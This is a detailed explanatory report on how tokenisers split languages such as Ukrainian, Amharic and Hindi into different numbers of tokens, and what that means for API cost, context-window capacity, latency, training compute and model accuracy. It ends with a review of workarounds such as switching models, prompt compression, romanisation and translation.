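Ahia and colleagues also found that extra tokens can make a model less useful by leaving no room in the prompt for worked examples. ChatGPT could then take in 4,096 tokens, including its answer, and it did better in most languages when the prompt included examples. Most of the Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one. The researchers suspected that examples would have helped in these languages too, but they could only infer this from the trend in other languages. BLOOMZ did not improve with examples in any language and sometimes copied phrases from them into its answers, so it lost nothing when they didn't fit.

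The study then compared costs with the Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and education, for the main country where each language is spoken. Languages of less developed countries tended to cost more on all three benchmarks, with rank correlations of about −0.41. The paper also concludes that speakers of these languages get poorer results, but its correlations clearly support this only for fact-checking. On the main summarisation benchmark, scores tended to be higher for languages of less developed countries, and on the other summarisation benchmark the two correlation measures had opposite signs.

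Prices and limits have changed a great deal since then. On o200k, Telugu's token premium is less than a quarter of what it was on ChatGPT's 2023 tokeniser, while Amharic's has fallen much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, about 256 times as large as ChatGPT's in 2023, so a few worked examples now fit in any language. Ahia and colleagues suggested that providers set prices by language or region, or stop charging by the token. Google was then charging by the character for its PaLM 2 model, but Petrov and colleagues found that this does not remove the disparity.

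### How much text fits in the context window

The number of words that fit in a context window is the window size divided by fertility. With o200k, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 52,000 of Ukrainian or 14,000 of Amharic. Ukrainian and Amharic translations use fewer words than the English, so those amounts hold the content of about 61,000 and 18,000 English words respectively. Instructions and the model's answer also take up part of the window.

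Larger context windows ease the shortage, but the difference between languages remains. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens. If it uses o200k, that would be about 756,000 words of English or 103,000 words of Amharic, which is roughly as many words as an English speaker can fit in a 128,000-token window.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* applied the same arithmetic to a tutoring service for beginners in Python. Its test items, translated into five languages, range from error messages such as "list index out of range" to explanations with code. Speakers of Bengali and Hindi checked the translations into those languages. The Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba versions are machine translations that the researchers inspected only for obvious faults.

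Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on o200k, so a 128,000-token window holds only as much Bengali content as 82,000 tokens would hold in English. A tutoring session has to fit earlier questions, documentation and worked examples into that space. The paper's cost estimates are small, from $0.06 per 1,000 calls for Arabic to $0.18 for Yoruba, but they cover only the input and imply an average English item of about 50 tokens. A longer lesson with written answers would cost proportionally more.

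The Bengali items keep Python's error names in English, as teachers of programming do, which lowers the token count. Counting only items written almost entirely in Bengali script raises the ratio for the longest items from 1.50 to 1.79. A ratio measured on ordinary prose may therefore overstate the extra tokens in technical text that mixes in English terms.

These figures describe how much text fits in the context window, not how well a model uses it. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation fills a 128,000-token window at turn 19 and an English one at turn 26, but the simulation doesn't test the quality of the answers. If a model's accuracy falls with the number of tokens in its prompt rather than the amount of content, it will start to fall at shorter document lengths in heavily split languages. Testing this would require comparing translations of the same documents at equal token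 counts and at equal content.

### Delay

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, which determines how long the user waits for the first token, according to an article in ACM Queue. During generation, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and generation run into different hardware limits, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can calculate. Generation is usually limited by memory speed, because for every new token the chips must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its saved record of the conversation so far, then do relatively little arithmetic with them. Prefill is about ten times faster per token than generation,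 according to *Find Where Inference Latency Lives*.

The delay for a complete answer is therefore

delay = prefill time + output tokens × time per output token

*How fast can an LLM go?* gives an example with 37 milliseconds of prefill and 12.75 milliseconds per output token. A 1,024-token answer then takes 13.1 seconds, nearly all of it for generation. At that speed, a 100-word English answer takes about 1.6 seconds to generate with the o200k tokeniser. The same content takes about 2.7 seconds in Ukrainian and 9 seconds in Amharic.

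How much this delay matters depends on the service. An assistant that shows its answer as it writes would still produce almost nine Amharic words a second, which is faster than most people read. But a program that needs the complete answer before it can act must wait the full 9 seconds. Extra tokens in the prompt add much less delay because prefill is fast.

Extra tokens also slow each step of generation a little, because the chips must read the KV cache, a saved record of the conversation that grows with every token. By the textbook's calculation, the cache for Llama 2 13B reaches 6.7 GB at 8,192 tokens, beside 26 GB for the model itself. The same conversation in a language that needs a sixth as many tokens would take only 1.1 GB. When a single user has the hardware, the chips read about 33 GB per output token instead of 27 GB, so each step takes about a fifth longer. Later models have much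 smaller caches, which weakens this effect. For an organisation that runs its own model, extra tokens therefore mean slower answers and fewer simultaneous users.

### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost of training?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, claim that a language with twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on. They argue that attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in a sequence, requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. They estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B cost $105 million, and that the same training would cost $420 million in a language with twice as many tokens and $2.6 billion in one with five times as many.

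That is true of attention within one sequence, but attention is only part of the computation, and developers cut training text into sequences of a fixed length. If a language needs twice as many tokens, its text fills twice as many sequences, each of which takes the same amount of compute as before.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the quantities needed to check this. Combining its two main results, the computing needed for training is about

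6 × N × P × (1 + T / 8D)

where N is the total number of training tokens, P the number of parameters, T the sequence length and D the length of the model's embeddings. The term T / 8D is the part that attention adds. Doubling N while T stays the same doubles the total.

Doubling both the number of tokens N and the sequence length T less than quadruples the computation at ordinary lengths. When T and the model width D are both 8,192, attention adds an eighth to the rest of the computation. Doubling N and T raises that share to a quarter, so the total grows 2.2 times. *Beyond Theoretical FLOPs* uses a slightly different formula, in which attention adds 17% for Llama 3 70B at this length, and this gives 2.3 times. The factor approaches four only when sequences are much longer than 8D, which is about 64,000 tokens for a large model.

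If training cost rose in proportion to tokens, the $105 million would become $210 million at twice the fertility and $525 million at five times. Lundin and colleagues' own table of costs for using a finished model is also proportional, so doubling the tokens doubles the price. Their training figures also assume that a developer trains on the same content however many tokens it takes. A developer with a fixed computing budget would spend the same amount in either language, but the model would see half as much text if each sentence took twice as many tokens.

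## Testing whether heavier splitting makes a model less accurate

Extra tokens directly raise prices and delays, but only experiments can show whether splitting a language's words into more pieces also makes a model less accurate in that language. If it does, a better tokeniser would give Ukrainian users more accurate answers as well as cheaper ones. Researchers have published many correlations that suggest it does, but most are weak and nearly all have a more ordinary explanation.

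### How splitting could do harm

One proposed mechanism is that heavier splitting leaves less text in each training sequence, because sequences have a fixed length in tokens. At the fertilities (tokens per word) Ovcharov measured, a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about 6,700 words of English, but about 3,800 words of Ukrainian with Llama 4's tokeniser and 2,300 with Qwen 3's. The model is then trained on less text at a time, and on less in total for the same computing budget, so it may learn less.

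Splitting also puts more tokens between related words. A subject and a verb ten words apart are about 22 tokens apart in Llama 4 and 36 in Qwen 3. Lundin and colleagues suggest that longer sequences make such long-range connections harder to learn.

A third mechanism is that small pieces carry little information about the word they belong to. Qwen 3's nine tokens for "відповідальність" ("responsibility") include the single letters в, і and д, which occur in thousands of unrelated words, so the model has to work out the word from several positions. Chiu thinks this is why models do better in languages where more words are single tokens. The extreme case is TinyLlama on Odia, where almost no token carries word content. According to *Efficiency Measured in English*, the text becomes seventeen times longer, yet the training loss still falls.

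Splitting also has benefits, since it lets a model build rare words from known pieces. Ukrainian nouns have many case forms, and a rare form with its own token would appear in few training examples, while a stem shared by all the forms would appear in many. We therefore can't work out from theory alone how much splitting is too much.

### Little text harms both the tokeniser and the model

A shortage of text in a language leads to heavy splitting, and it also means that the model learns less about the language. Accuracy would therefore fall as fertility rises even if splitting did no harm.

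This problem has existed since the measure was introduced. Rust and colleagues (2021) found that fertility correlated with performance in multilingual models of the mBERT generation, which fill in hidden words instead of writing text. Ovcharov notes that they also found that performance followed each language's share of the training data, and treated fertility as a stand-in for that share.

To separate the effect of heavier splitting from that of scarce training text, researchers need to either adjust for the amount of training text, which companies rarely disclose, or hold it constant. The most informative languages are those with only one of these problems, such as languages that have little text online but use Latin letters and so need fewer tokens.

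### Sixteen African languages

Lundin and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that professionals translated into 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI has not published the tokeniser of its o1 model, so the fertility analysis covers only the other ten models.

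For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting a language's accuracy from its fertility (tokens per word). All 50 lines slope downward, with slopes from −0.002 to −0.185. On the steepest, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, predicted accuracy falls by 18.5 percentage points with each extra token per word.

Of the 50 slopes, 24 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Two or three would be expected to pass that threshold by chance if fertility were unrelated to accuracy, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. After the correction, 12 slopes remained significant.

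| Model | English accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy, African languages (%) | Significant slopes, out of 5 | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2 | 62.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4 | 54.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8 | 51.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 49.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.2 | 39.0 | 5 | 3 |
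| Phi-4 | 77.4 | 37.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.2 | 33.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aya 23 35B | 57.4 | 23.5 | 4 | 1 |

Ten of the 12 surviving slopes belong to the four models that did worst in African languages, and none belong to the three that did best. The subject matters too, since five of the 12 are in microeconomics and none are in global facts. Fertility explains 52% of the variation in accuracy in the strongest case and less than 10% in 14 of the 50 cases.

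All 50 slopes are negative, but they aren't 50 independent tests, because all ten models answered the same questions in the same languages. A language with little text in one company's training data usually has little in the others' too, so it shifts all the slopes in the same direction. Lundin and colleagues say that fertility varies with the amount of training data and that their study can't separate their effects.

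Their own results include a comparison between two models with the same tokeniser, DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, scored 67.1% in African languages, against 54.0% for V3. The two models' English scores were within two points of each other, so better training closed a good part of the gap with English without changing how the models split text.

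The p-values and adjusted R² values match 17 data points per line, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra point is English, which has low fertility and much higher scores, it would steepen every line. Aya 23's results suggest that the extra point might be English. Aya averaged 23.5% in African languages, slightly worse than guessing, so its accuracy had little real variation for fertility to explain. Yet its line for elementary mathematics fits better than any of the other 49 lines. A single English point, at 42% against an African average of 26%, could produce that fit.

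### Wolof and Amharic

Somide compared GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages with each language's fertility ratio on the model's tokeniser, o200k, and found no significant relationship, with a correlation of 0.039 (p = 0.89). Accuracy was the average of three published tests: AfriMMLU, a logical inference test and a set of school mathematics problems. Without Amharic, the only one of these languages not written in Latin letters, the correlation was 0.207 (p = 0.48).

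| Language | Fertility ratio on o200k | GPT-4o mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 69.1 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 63.2 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3 |
| Akan/Twi | 1.57 | 41.6 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0 |

Wolof and Swahili have almost the same fertility ratio, but GPT-4o scores twice as high in Swahili. Amharic takes nearly five times as many tokens per word as Wolof, yet GPT-4o does much better in it. Somide attributes the gap between Amharic and Wolof to training data, in which Amharic news and religious texts are fairly common and Wolof text is scarce. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much training text either language had.

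GPT-4o is fairly competent in Amharic despite extreme splitting of Amharic text. The splitting may still have made it less accurate, but nobody knows how GPT-4o would have done with a better Amharic vocabulary.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' use of different tests explains little of the difference between their results. Both ran the same version of GPT-4o on AfriMMLU, which was one of Somide's three tests. Somide's AfriMMLU scores alone give a correlation between splitting and accuracy of about −0.06, while Lundin and colleagues' correlations for GPT-4o range from −0.29 to −0.50 across the five subjects. Average accuracy in African languages is nearly the same in both studies, at about 61% and 62%.

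The fertility figures, however, disagree sharply. Lundin and colleagues give 2.8 tokens per word for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu, and place Amharic in the middle of their range. Somide found that Amharic takes far more tokens per word than Swahili or Zulu on nearly every tokeniser. On Llama 3.1, it takes about 12.

The data behind the steep Llama slope can't include a fertility of 12 for Amharic. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviation of accuracy to that of fertility. For microeconomics, the slope is −0.185 and the correlation is −0.69. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can be at most about 0.5, which limits that of fertility to about 1.9. One language at 12 and sixteen others near 2.7 would give a standard deviation of about 2.3. Lundin and colleagues must therefore have counted Amharic's words or tokens differently,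 but they define fertility only as tokens divided by words.

The sign of the correlation also depends on whether English is included. Across Somide's 14 Latin-script languages, the correlation between fertility ratio and AfriMMLU accuracy is about +0.16. Adding English, with a ratio of 1 and the 88.6% accuracy that Lundin and colleagues report for GPT-4o, changes it to −0.17.

The two studies' results for GPT-4o conflict less than their main findings suggest, and neither rules out a moderate effect. None of Lundin and colleagues' five GPT-4o slopes is statistically significant after correction. Somide's correlation, based on 15 languages, has a 95% range of about −0.48 to +0.54, which includes four of the five correlations in the other study.

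Somide's study compared languages within one model, so it doesn't support the conclusion that a team can choose a cheaper tokeniser without losing quality. A team that moves from GPT-4o to Gemma 4 to use fewer tokens for Amharic changes the whole model, and would have to test Gemma 4 in Amharic to find out how the answers change.

### Seven models on Ukrainian

Comparing several models on one language avoids differences between languages, but the models also differ from each other. Ovcharov compared models on Ukrainian using a grammar and spelling exam of 347 expert-written multiple-choice questions, and 273 court decisions. For each decision, the model had to name the type of case, classify its outcome and list the laws cited. In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the cited laws a model found with how many of the laws it listed were correct. The last row gives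 each column's rank correlation with tokens per word, calculated from Ovcharov's figures.

| Model | Tokens per word, legal text | Grammar (%) | Case type (%) | Case outcome (%) | Laws cited (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.43 | 57.3 | 98.9 | 91.2 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.65 | 33.4 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.06 | 51.0 | 95.6 | 91.6 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 3.08 | 27.7 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 0.543 |
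| Nova Pro | 3.61 | 42.9 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 0.575 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.89 | 42.1 | 97.4 | 93.8 | 0.463 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.90 | 34.6 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 0.514 |
| Rank correlation | | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.11 | −0.29 |

With seven models, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant, and none of these comes close. Ovcharov reports −0.43 (p = 0.34) for the grammar exam, using the doubtful lower fertility for Nova Pro. The corrected fertility gives −0.32.

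Llama 4 has the lowest fertility and the best grammar score, which fits the hypothesis. But Llama 3.3, whose fertility is only slightly higher, scored 24 points lower, and the two Qwen 3 models are 7.5 points apart even though they share a tokeniser. Differences of that size that don't come from splitting would hide a modest effect of the tokeniser.

The results on court decisions are no clearer. Qwen 3 235B beat Llama 4 at classifying outcomes, 93.8% to 91.2%, although it needs 60% more tokens for the same text. The gap is within the margin of error, and the task is a poor way to tell models apart, because the claim was granted in 230 of the 273 cases and a program that always answered "granted" would score 84%. Llama 4 did better than Qwen 3 235B on the other two tasks. The citation scores are rough, since the reference list came from an automatic search that missed about 45% of the laws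 cited.

Ovcharov also found that adding worked examples to the prompt cut Qwen 3 235B's accuracy on case outcomes from 93.8% to 67.8%, but improved its classification of news topics in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech. In all four languages, the examples lowered Llama 4's accuracy on the news task and raised Nemotron's. The effect therefore depends on the model and the task, not on how the tokeniser splits the language.

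### Adjusting for the amount of text

Chiu tried to correct for training data statistically. Chiu first compared 22 models on English benchmarks. The strongest correlation between any tokeniser measure and any benchmark was −0.38, for fertility and a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It was not significant, and it shrank to −0.26 after Chiu allowed for model size, since larger models tend to have better tokenisers and better scores.

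The second part used a multilingual version of the same test, with 7 models in 11 languages, giving 77 scores. The languages don't include Ukrainian or Russian, so the faulty Russian figures elsewhere in the paper don't affect this result. Chiu fitted a statistical model that allows for each language model's size and general ability. The best predictor of the score was the share of words that the tokeniser keeps whole. A share one standard deviation higher went with a score 5.7 points higher.

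Fertility did worse, predicting a drop of 1.3 points per standard deviation that was just short of significance (p = 0.065). Its significance depended on which rough measure of a language's training text Chiu added. The p-value rose to 0.14 with the number of Wikipedia articles in the language, but fell below 0.001 with the share of the vocabulary belonging to the language's script.

The share of whole words remained significant throughout, but the reported p-values are too small. Chiu's statistical model accounts for the 77 scores coming from only 7 models, but not for their coming from only 11 languages. A language that scores low in one model usually scores low in the others, so the data contain much less evidence than 77 independent measurements would.

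A further analysis covered five sizes of Qwen 2.5, which share a tokeniser and a mix of training data. English scores rose by 34.9 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, and Hindi scores by 25.8. Across the 11 languages, the gain correlated strongly with the share of whole words (0.91), and still did after adjustment for Wikipedia size (0.78). Because the tokeniser never changes, this is still a comparison between languages, although Chiu calls it a controlled experiment. Qwen's developers had far more English than Hindi text to train on, and Wikipedia size is a coarse measure of that difference.

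Dixit and Dixit avoid some of these problems by comparing the same sentences in two scripts. They also measured how well mBERT and XLM-R predicted the text, in bits per character, where lower is better. For the more heavily split script, mBERT needed 19.7% more bits per character and XLM-R needed 47.1% more.

As with the token counts, the amount of training text in each script could explain the difference. XLM-R's values are also implausibly high, at 12.19 bits per character for the better script and 17.94 for the worse one. An uncompressed Latin letter takes only 8 bits and a Cyrillic letter 16, and a model that predicted the text at all well would need far fewer. The rough conversion between scripts may partly explain the high values.

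### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

The cleanest evidence comes from training several models on the same text with different tokenisers, so that the amount of text can't explain any difference. Most of this work concerns English, and Arnett and colleagues describe the findings as unsettled. Gallé (2019) and Goldman and colleagues (2024) found that models did better when their tokenisers packed text into fewer tokens. Schmidt and colleagues (2024), who tested only English, varied several features of the tokeniser separately and found no relationship between token count and performance. Because of Schmidt and colleagues' result, Arimbur and colleagues made no claims about model quality when they compared tokenisers for Indian languages.

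A null result in English is weak evidence about Ukrainian, because tokenisers differ much less in how heavily they split English. Chiu measured English fertility of 1.42 to 1.67 tokens per word across tokenisers released over six years, while Dobrovolskyi measured Ukrainian fertility of 1.75 to 3.33. An effect too small to detect when the token count varies by a sixth could be substantial when it nearly doubles.

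*Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training: Negligible or Crucial?* (Ali et al., 2024) went beyond English, and later papers cite it for different conclusions. Chiu says it found that the choice of tokeniser has a negligible effect on English performance when computing power is held constant. Lundin and colleagues cite it as evidence, from European languages, that the choice can affect performance and raise training costs by 68%. Both accounts can be right if the tokeniser matters little for English and more for other languages, as one would expect if heavy splitting makes models less accurate.

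### A test that would settle it for Ukrainian

The best test would be to train several small models from scratch on the same mixture of Ukrainian and English text, changing only the tokeniser. This is feasible, since Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such models for *TokSuite*. To vary only the splitting of Ukrainian, one could take a single good tokeniser and switch off a growing share of the merges that build Cyrillic tokens. English text would produce the same tokens in every model, and leaving the unused entries in place would keep the vocabulary size fixed. Training at four or five levels, from about 2 to 4 tokens per Ukrainian word, would show whether accuracy falls steadily or only beyond some point.

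The developers would have to decide whether to train both models on the same number of words or the same number of tokens. Ten billion Ukrainian words make 21.6 billion tokens at a fertility of 2.16 and 36.2 billion at 3.62. Training on the same words gives the heavily split model more computation, while training both on 21.6 billion tokens gives it only about 6 billion words. Matching the words tests whether short pieces are harder to learn from, and matching the tokens measures the full loss of accuracy for a developer on a fixed budget. Both versions are worth running, with two or three repetitions of each model, since two training runs with the same tokeniser also differ a little.

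Models with different tokenisers can be compared fairly by their loss in bits per character or per byte of the same text. Training loss per token is misleading because it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. For example, one model might split a ten-letter word into two tokens with a loss of 6 bits each, or 12 bits in total. Another might split it into five tokens with a loss of 3 bits each, or 15 bits in total. The second model's loss is half as large per token but higher per letter, at 1.5 bits against 1.2.

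The models also need to be tested on real tasks, with enough questions to detect small differences in accuracy. With a 347-question exam like Ovcharov's, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about ±7 percentage points, if we treat their answers as independent. Narrowing that to ±2 points takes about 5,000 questions. Reading comprehension with documents of several lengths would show whether accuracy falls because less text fits into the context window. Tasks that depend on spelling would test the effect of the tokens themselves. *Comparative Analysis of the Intrinsic Metrics for Tokenizers*, a study of Hindi and Marathi, combines question answering with two such tasks, transliteration and converting spelling to pronunciation.

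Few teams will run this experiment, but weaker tests can still answer narrower questions. To choose between existing models, a team should score them on a few hundred of its own Ukrainian tasks and use fertility only to estimate cost, because fertility predicted none of Ovcharov's rankings. The team can also compare two models that share a tokeniser. If their scores differ as much as those of models with different tokenisers, the differences can't be attributed to splitting.

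A team that gives an existing model a new vocabulary normally also trains it on more Ukrainian text, which can raise accuracy by itself. To attribute a gain to the vocabulary, the team needs to train a second copy of the model on the same additional text with the old tokeniser.

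## Reducing the token count without changing the model

Someone who uses a model through an API can't change its tokeniser, but can send the text to another model, shorten it, spell it in Latin letters or translate it into English. Switching to another model usually saves the most money. Spelling Ukrainian in Latin letters usually increases the bill.

### Choosing another model

Models are best compared by the cost of the same text, because a lower price per token can still give a higher bill, as the support-bot estimates showed for Hindi. The effect is larger in Amharic. In October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, according to the price list in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026). Gemma 4 cost $0.39 for input and $0.97 for output in June, according to Somide. The table gives the bill for a million requests,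 each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output.

| Model | Tokens per Amharic word | Amharic bill | English bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9.33 | $7,000 | $920 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.04 | $4,130 | $1,670 |

DeepSeek's model is cheaper per token than Gemma 4 for both input and output, and costs 45% less in English. In Amharic it costs 69% more, because its tokeniser produces three times as many tokens. At DeepSeek's peak price, which is twice as high, it would cost 3.4 times as much as Gemma 4 in Amharic.

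The differences are smaller for Ukrainian but can still change which model is cheaper. On the news sentences that Ovcharov measured, DeepSeek's tokeniser needs 25% more tokens than o200k, so DeepSeek saves money only if its price per token is more than 20% lower. Models with the same prices can also differ in cost per job. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in October, but if Sonnet 5.5 uses Claude's newest tokeniser, which splits English into more tokens than competing tokenisers do, the same job costs over 50% more with Claude.

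Counting tokens with a downloaded tokeniser can underestimate the bill. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen 3.5 9B used about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's models for the same prompts. It attributes this to the tokeniser, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Dobrovolskyi measured nearly the same number of tokens per English word for Qwen 3.5 (1.05) and o200k (1.03). The prompts involved software tools, and the format in which Qwen receives the tool descriptions may explain the rest. It is safer to send the same fifty texts to each candidate and add up the token counts that the provider returns with each answer. Those counts also include reasoning tokens, which many models write before the answer and which providers charge as output.

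The cheaper model may give worse answers in the language, so the team also has to score both models on its own tasks. The switch has failed if the cost per correct answer goes up, even if the bill goes down.

### Compressing the prompt

A compressor is a small program that deletes less important words from a prompt before the user sends it. The best-known is LLMLingua-2. To build it, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to shorten English meeting transcripts by removing words, without adding, changing or reordering any. A program then matched each short version to its original and labelled every original word "preserve" or "discard".

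LLMLingua-2 uses these labels to train XLM-RoBERTa, a fairly small multilingual model that reads the words on both sides of each word, to estimate the probability that a word is worth keeping. To cut a prompt to half its length, it keeps the half of the words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. On English meeting transcripts, this cut prompts from about 3,000 tokens to 970, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers fell only from 87.8% to 86.9%.

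Dobrovolskyi tested prompt compression on Ukrainian, using 1,536 products from an online shop and 145 automatically generated questions about prices, ratings and brands. A search program selected products for each question, and LLMLingua-2 compressed their descriptions. This reduced the token count by 47 to 49% on six tokenisers, for example from 1,450 tokens per question to 740 on o200k. The search found the products needed for only 80 of the 145 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 74 of those correctly from the full descriptions and the same 74 from the compressed ones.

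None of the 74 answers was lost, but the true loss rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test also covers only one kind of text, which suits the method because each answer is a number or a name that appears in one place. Dobrovolskyi adds that compression brings Ukrainian below the English token count on four of the six tokenisers, but the English count is an estimate and the English text was not compressed.

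Compression does much more damage when the answer depends on whole sentences. *Lost in Compression* (Lukauskas, 2026) applied LLMLingua-2 to 300 reading-comprehension questions in ten languages, using the same passages in each. The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy in two of those languages.

| Share of the passage requested | English (%) | Ukrainian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 97.0 | 95.0 |
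| 75% | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| 33% | 85.7 | 72.0 |
| No passage | 70.3 | 69.3 |

When passages were compressed to half their length, the setting closest to the shop test, scores fell 12 points in Ukrainian and 7 in English. At a third of the length, the Ukrainian passage was barely more useful than no passage. Lukauskas traces the gap to the compressor's English training labels. XProvence, a compressor trained on examples in 16 languages, showed no gap on GPT-5.4 mini, even in Ukrainian, which was not one of the 16. But XProvence needs the question before it can compress a passage, and its licence does not allow commercial use.

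A simple alternative did about as well in Ukrainian. Deleting very common words and reducing the others to their dictionary forms kept about 72% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of 90.7%. In English the same rule scored only 82.3%. The Ukrainian result counts against Lukauskas's suggestion that LLMLingua-2 harms performance in languages like Ukrainian by removing the case endings that show who did what to whom, because dictionary forms lose those endings too.

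Compressors can fail without an error message. At its more aggressive setting, a later version of XProvence returned empty text for 92% of Chinese passages. Teams should therefore log the token count before and after compression and look into any request where the reduction differs much from the requested amount.

Longer answers are another warning sign. Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage*, used LLMLingua-2 to shorten programming tasks written in Turkish, Arabic, Chinese and mixtures of languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 95% to 35%, and its answers became almost three times as long, so the bill rose by 159% despite the shorter prompts.

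Even when compression works, it shortens only the input. If input and output are equally long and output tokens cost four times as much, halving the input saves 10% of the bill. Compression can also raise the bill when many questions use the same document. GPT-6.1 Sol charges $2 per million input tokens but only $0.10 per million cached ones, so a cached document of 10,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent per question. If a compressor halves the document differently for each question, the cached copy can't be used, and the remaining 5,000 tokens cost one cent.

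### Writing in Latin letters

Writing Ukrainian in Latin letters might reduce the token count, because tokenisers handle English well. Dobrovolskyi tested this on 2.79 million Ukrainian word forms with three official romanisation systems. The table gives the change in token count compared with Cyrillic.

| Spelling system | o200k | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 | Mistral Small | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
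| Passport spelling | +2.4% | +9.5% | +5.8% | +2.4% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Letters with accents | +10.8% | +19.0% | +15.5% | +10.4% | +12.0% | +7.6% |
| Pairs of letters | +10.2% | +17.5% | +13.8% | +9.4% | +11.6% | +4.0% |

The only saving is 3.6%, for passport spelling on Grok, which splits Cyrillic more heavily than the other five. The increase is largest on Llama 4, which handles Cyrillic best. The increase may be larger in ordinary text than in the table, because each form counts only once in the word list and common words are the most likely to have their own Cyrillic tokens.

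Older tokenisers gave the opposite result because they had few Cyrillic tokens. cl100k split Ukrainian words into short pieces, while their Latin spellings could reuse pieces learned from English. Newer tokenisers have learned many longer Cyrillic pieces, which Latin spellings can't use.

Arimbur and colleagues found the same reversal in South Asian languages, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages per language that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters. Romanised Hindi took 0.40 times as many tokens as Devanagari on cl100k, 1.08 times as many on o200k and 1.76 times as many on Sarvam-1, a tokeniser built for Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that romanised text took 1.84 times as many tokens on average across eight Indian languages on its own tokeniser, and 2.58 times as many for Tamil. Even where romanisation reduced the token count, a better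 tokeniser reduced it more. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English on cl100k. Romanising it would have brought that down to about 1.9, while o200k needs 1.57 in Devanagari.

The best script for reducing the token count depends on the language. In Dobrovolskyi's five-language comparison, the script that needed fewer tokens was always the one most used online for that language. Kazakh web pages are still mostly in Cyrillic, but Kazakhstan is moving towards a Latin alphabet, so its AI costs could rise until tokenisers have learned from enough Latin-script Kazakh. The difference between scripts can also be very small. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that Gemma's token counts for the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic differed by only one or two tokens on average.

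Writing in Latin letters still reduces the token count where a tokeniser has almost no entries for a script. On o200k, Bambara takes 8.92 times as many tokens per word as English when written in N'Ko, but 1.98 times as many in its Latin alphabet, according to Somide. That alphabet is already in ordinary use, so no new spelling is needed.

The passport system, which produces the fewest tokens of the three for Ukrainian, also loses information. It drops the soft sign, so "рис" ("rice") and "рись" ("lynx") both become "rys". *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on romanised text did only 0.5 to 1.3% worse on average than models trained on the original scripts. A commercial model that has seen little romanised Ukrainian could do much worse, and none of these studies tested one. Anyone considering romanisation can first count the tokens of a sample in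 both scripts, which for Ukrainian will usually be enough to decide.

### Translating to English and back

Translating into English reduces the token count on nearly every tokeniser, but it saves money only if the translation is almost free. At 2.45 tokens per word, GPT-4o costs 2.6 cents to read 850 Ukrainian words and write 850 in reply. If GPT-4o also translates the request into English and the answer back into Ukrainian, the three calls cost 5.7 cents, because the user pays for the English text as well as the Ukrainian. The translator therefore has to be a much cheaper model or one that runs on the user's own computer.

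Lukauskas used a small free model, NLLB-200, to translate reading-comprehension passages into English before giving them to GPT-5.4 mini. The test had 60 questions each in Polish, Latvian, Finnish, Estonian and Lithuanian. Translation saved 35 to 44% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points in Polish, 10 in Estonian and about 6 on average. The passages had been translated from English, which probably made them easier to translate back, so accuracy could fall further on documents originally written in Ukrainian. NLLB-200's licence doesn't allow commercial use.

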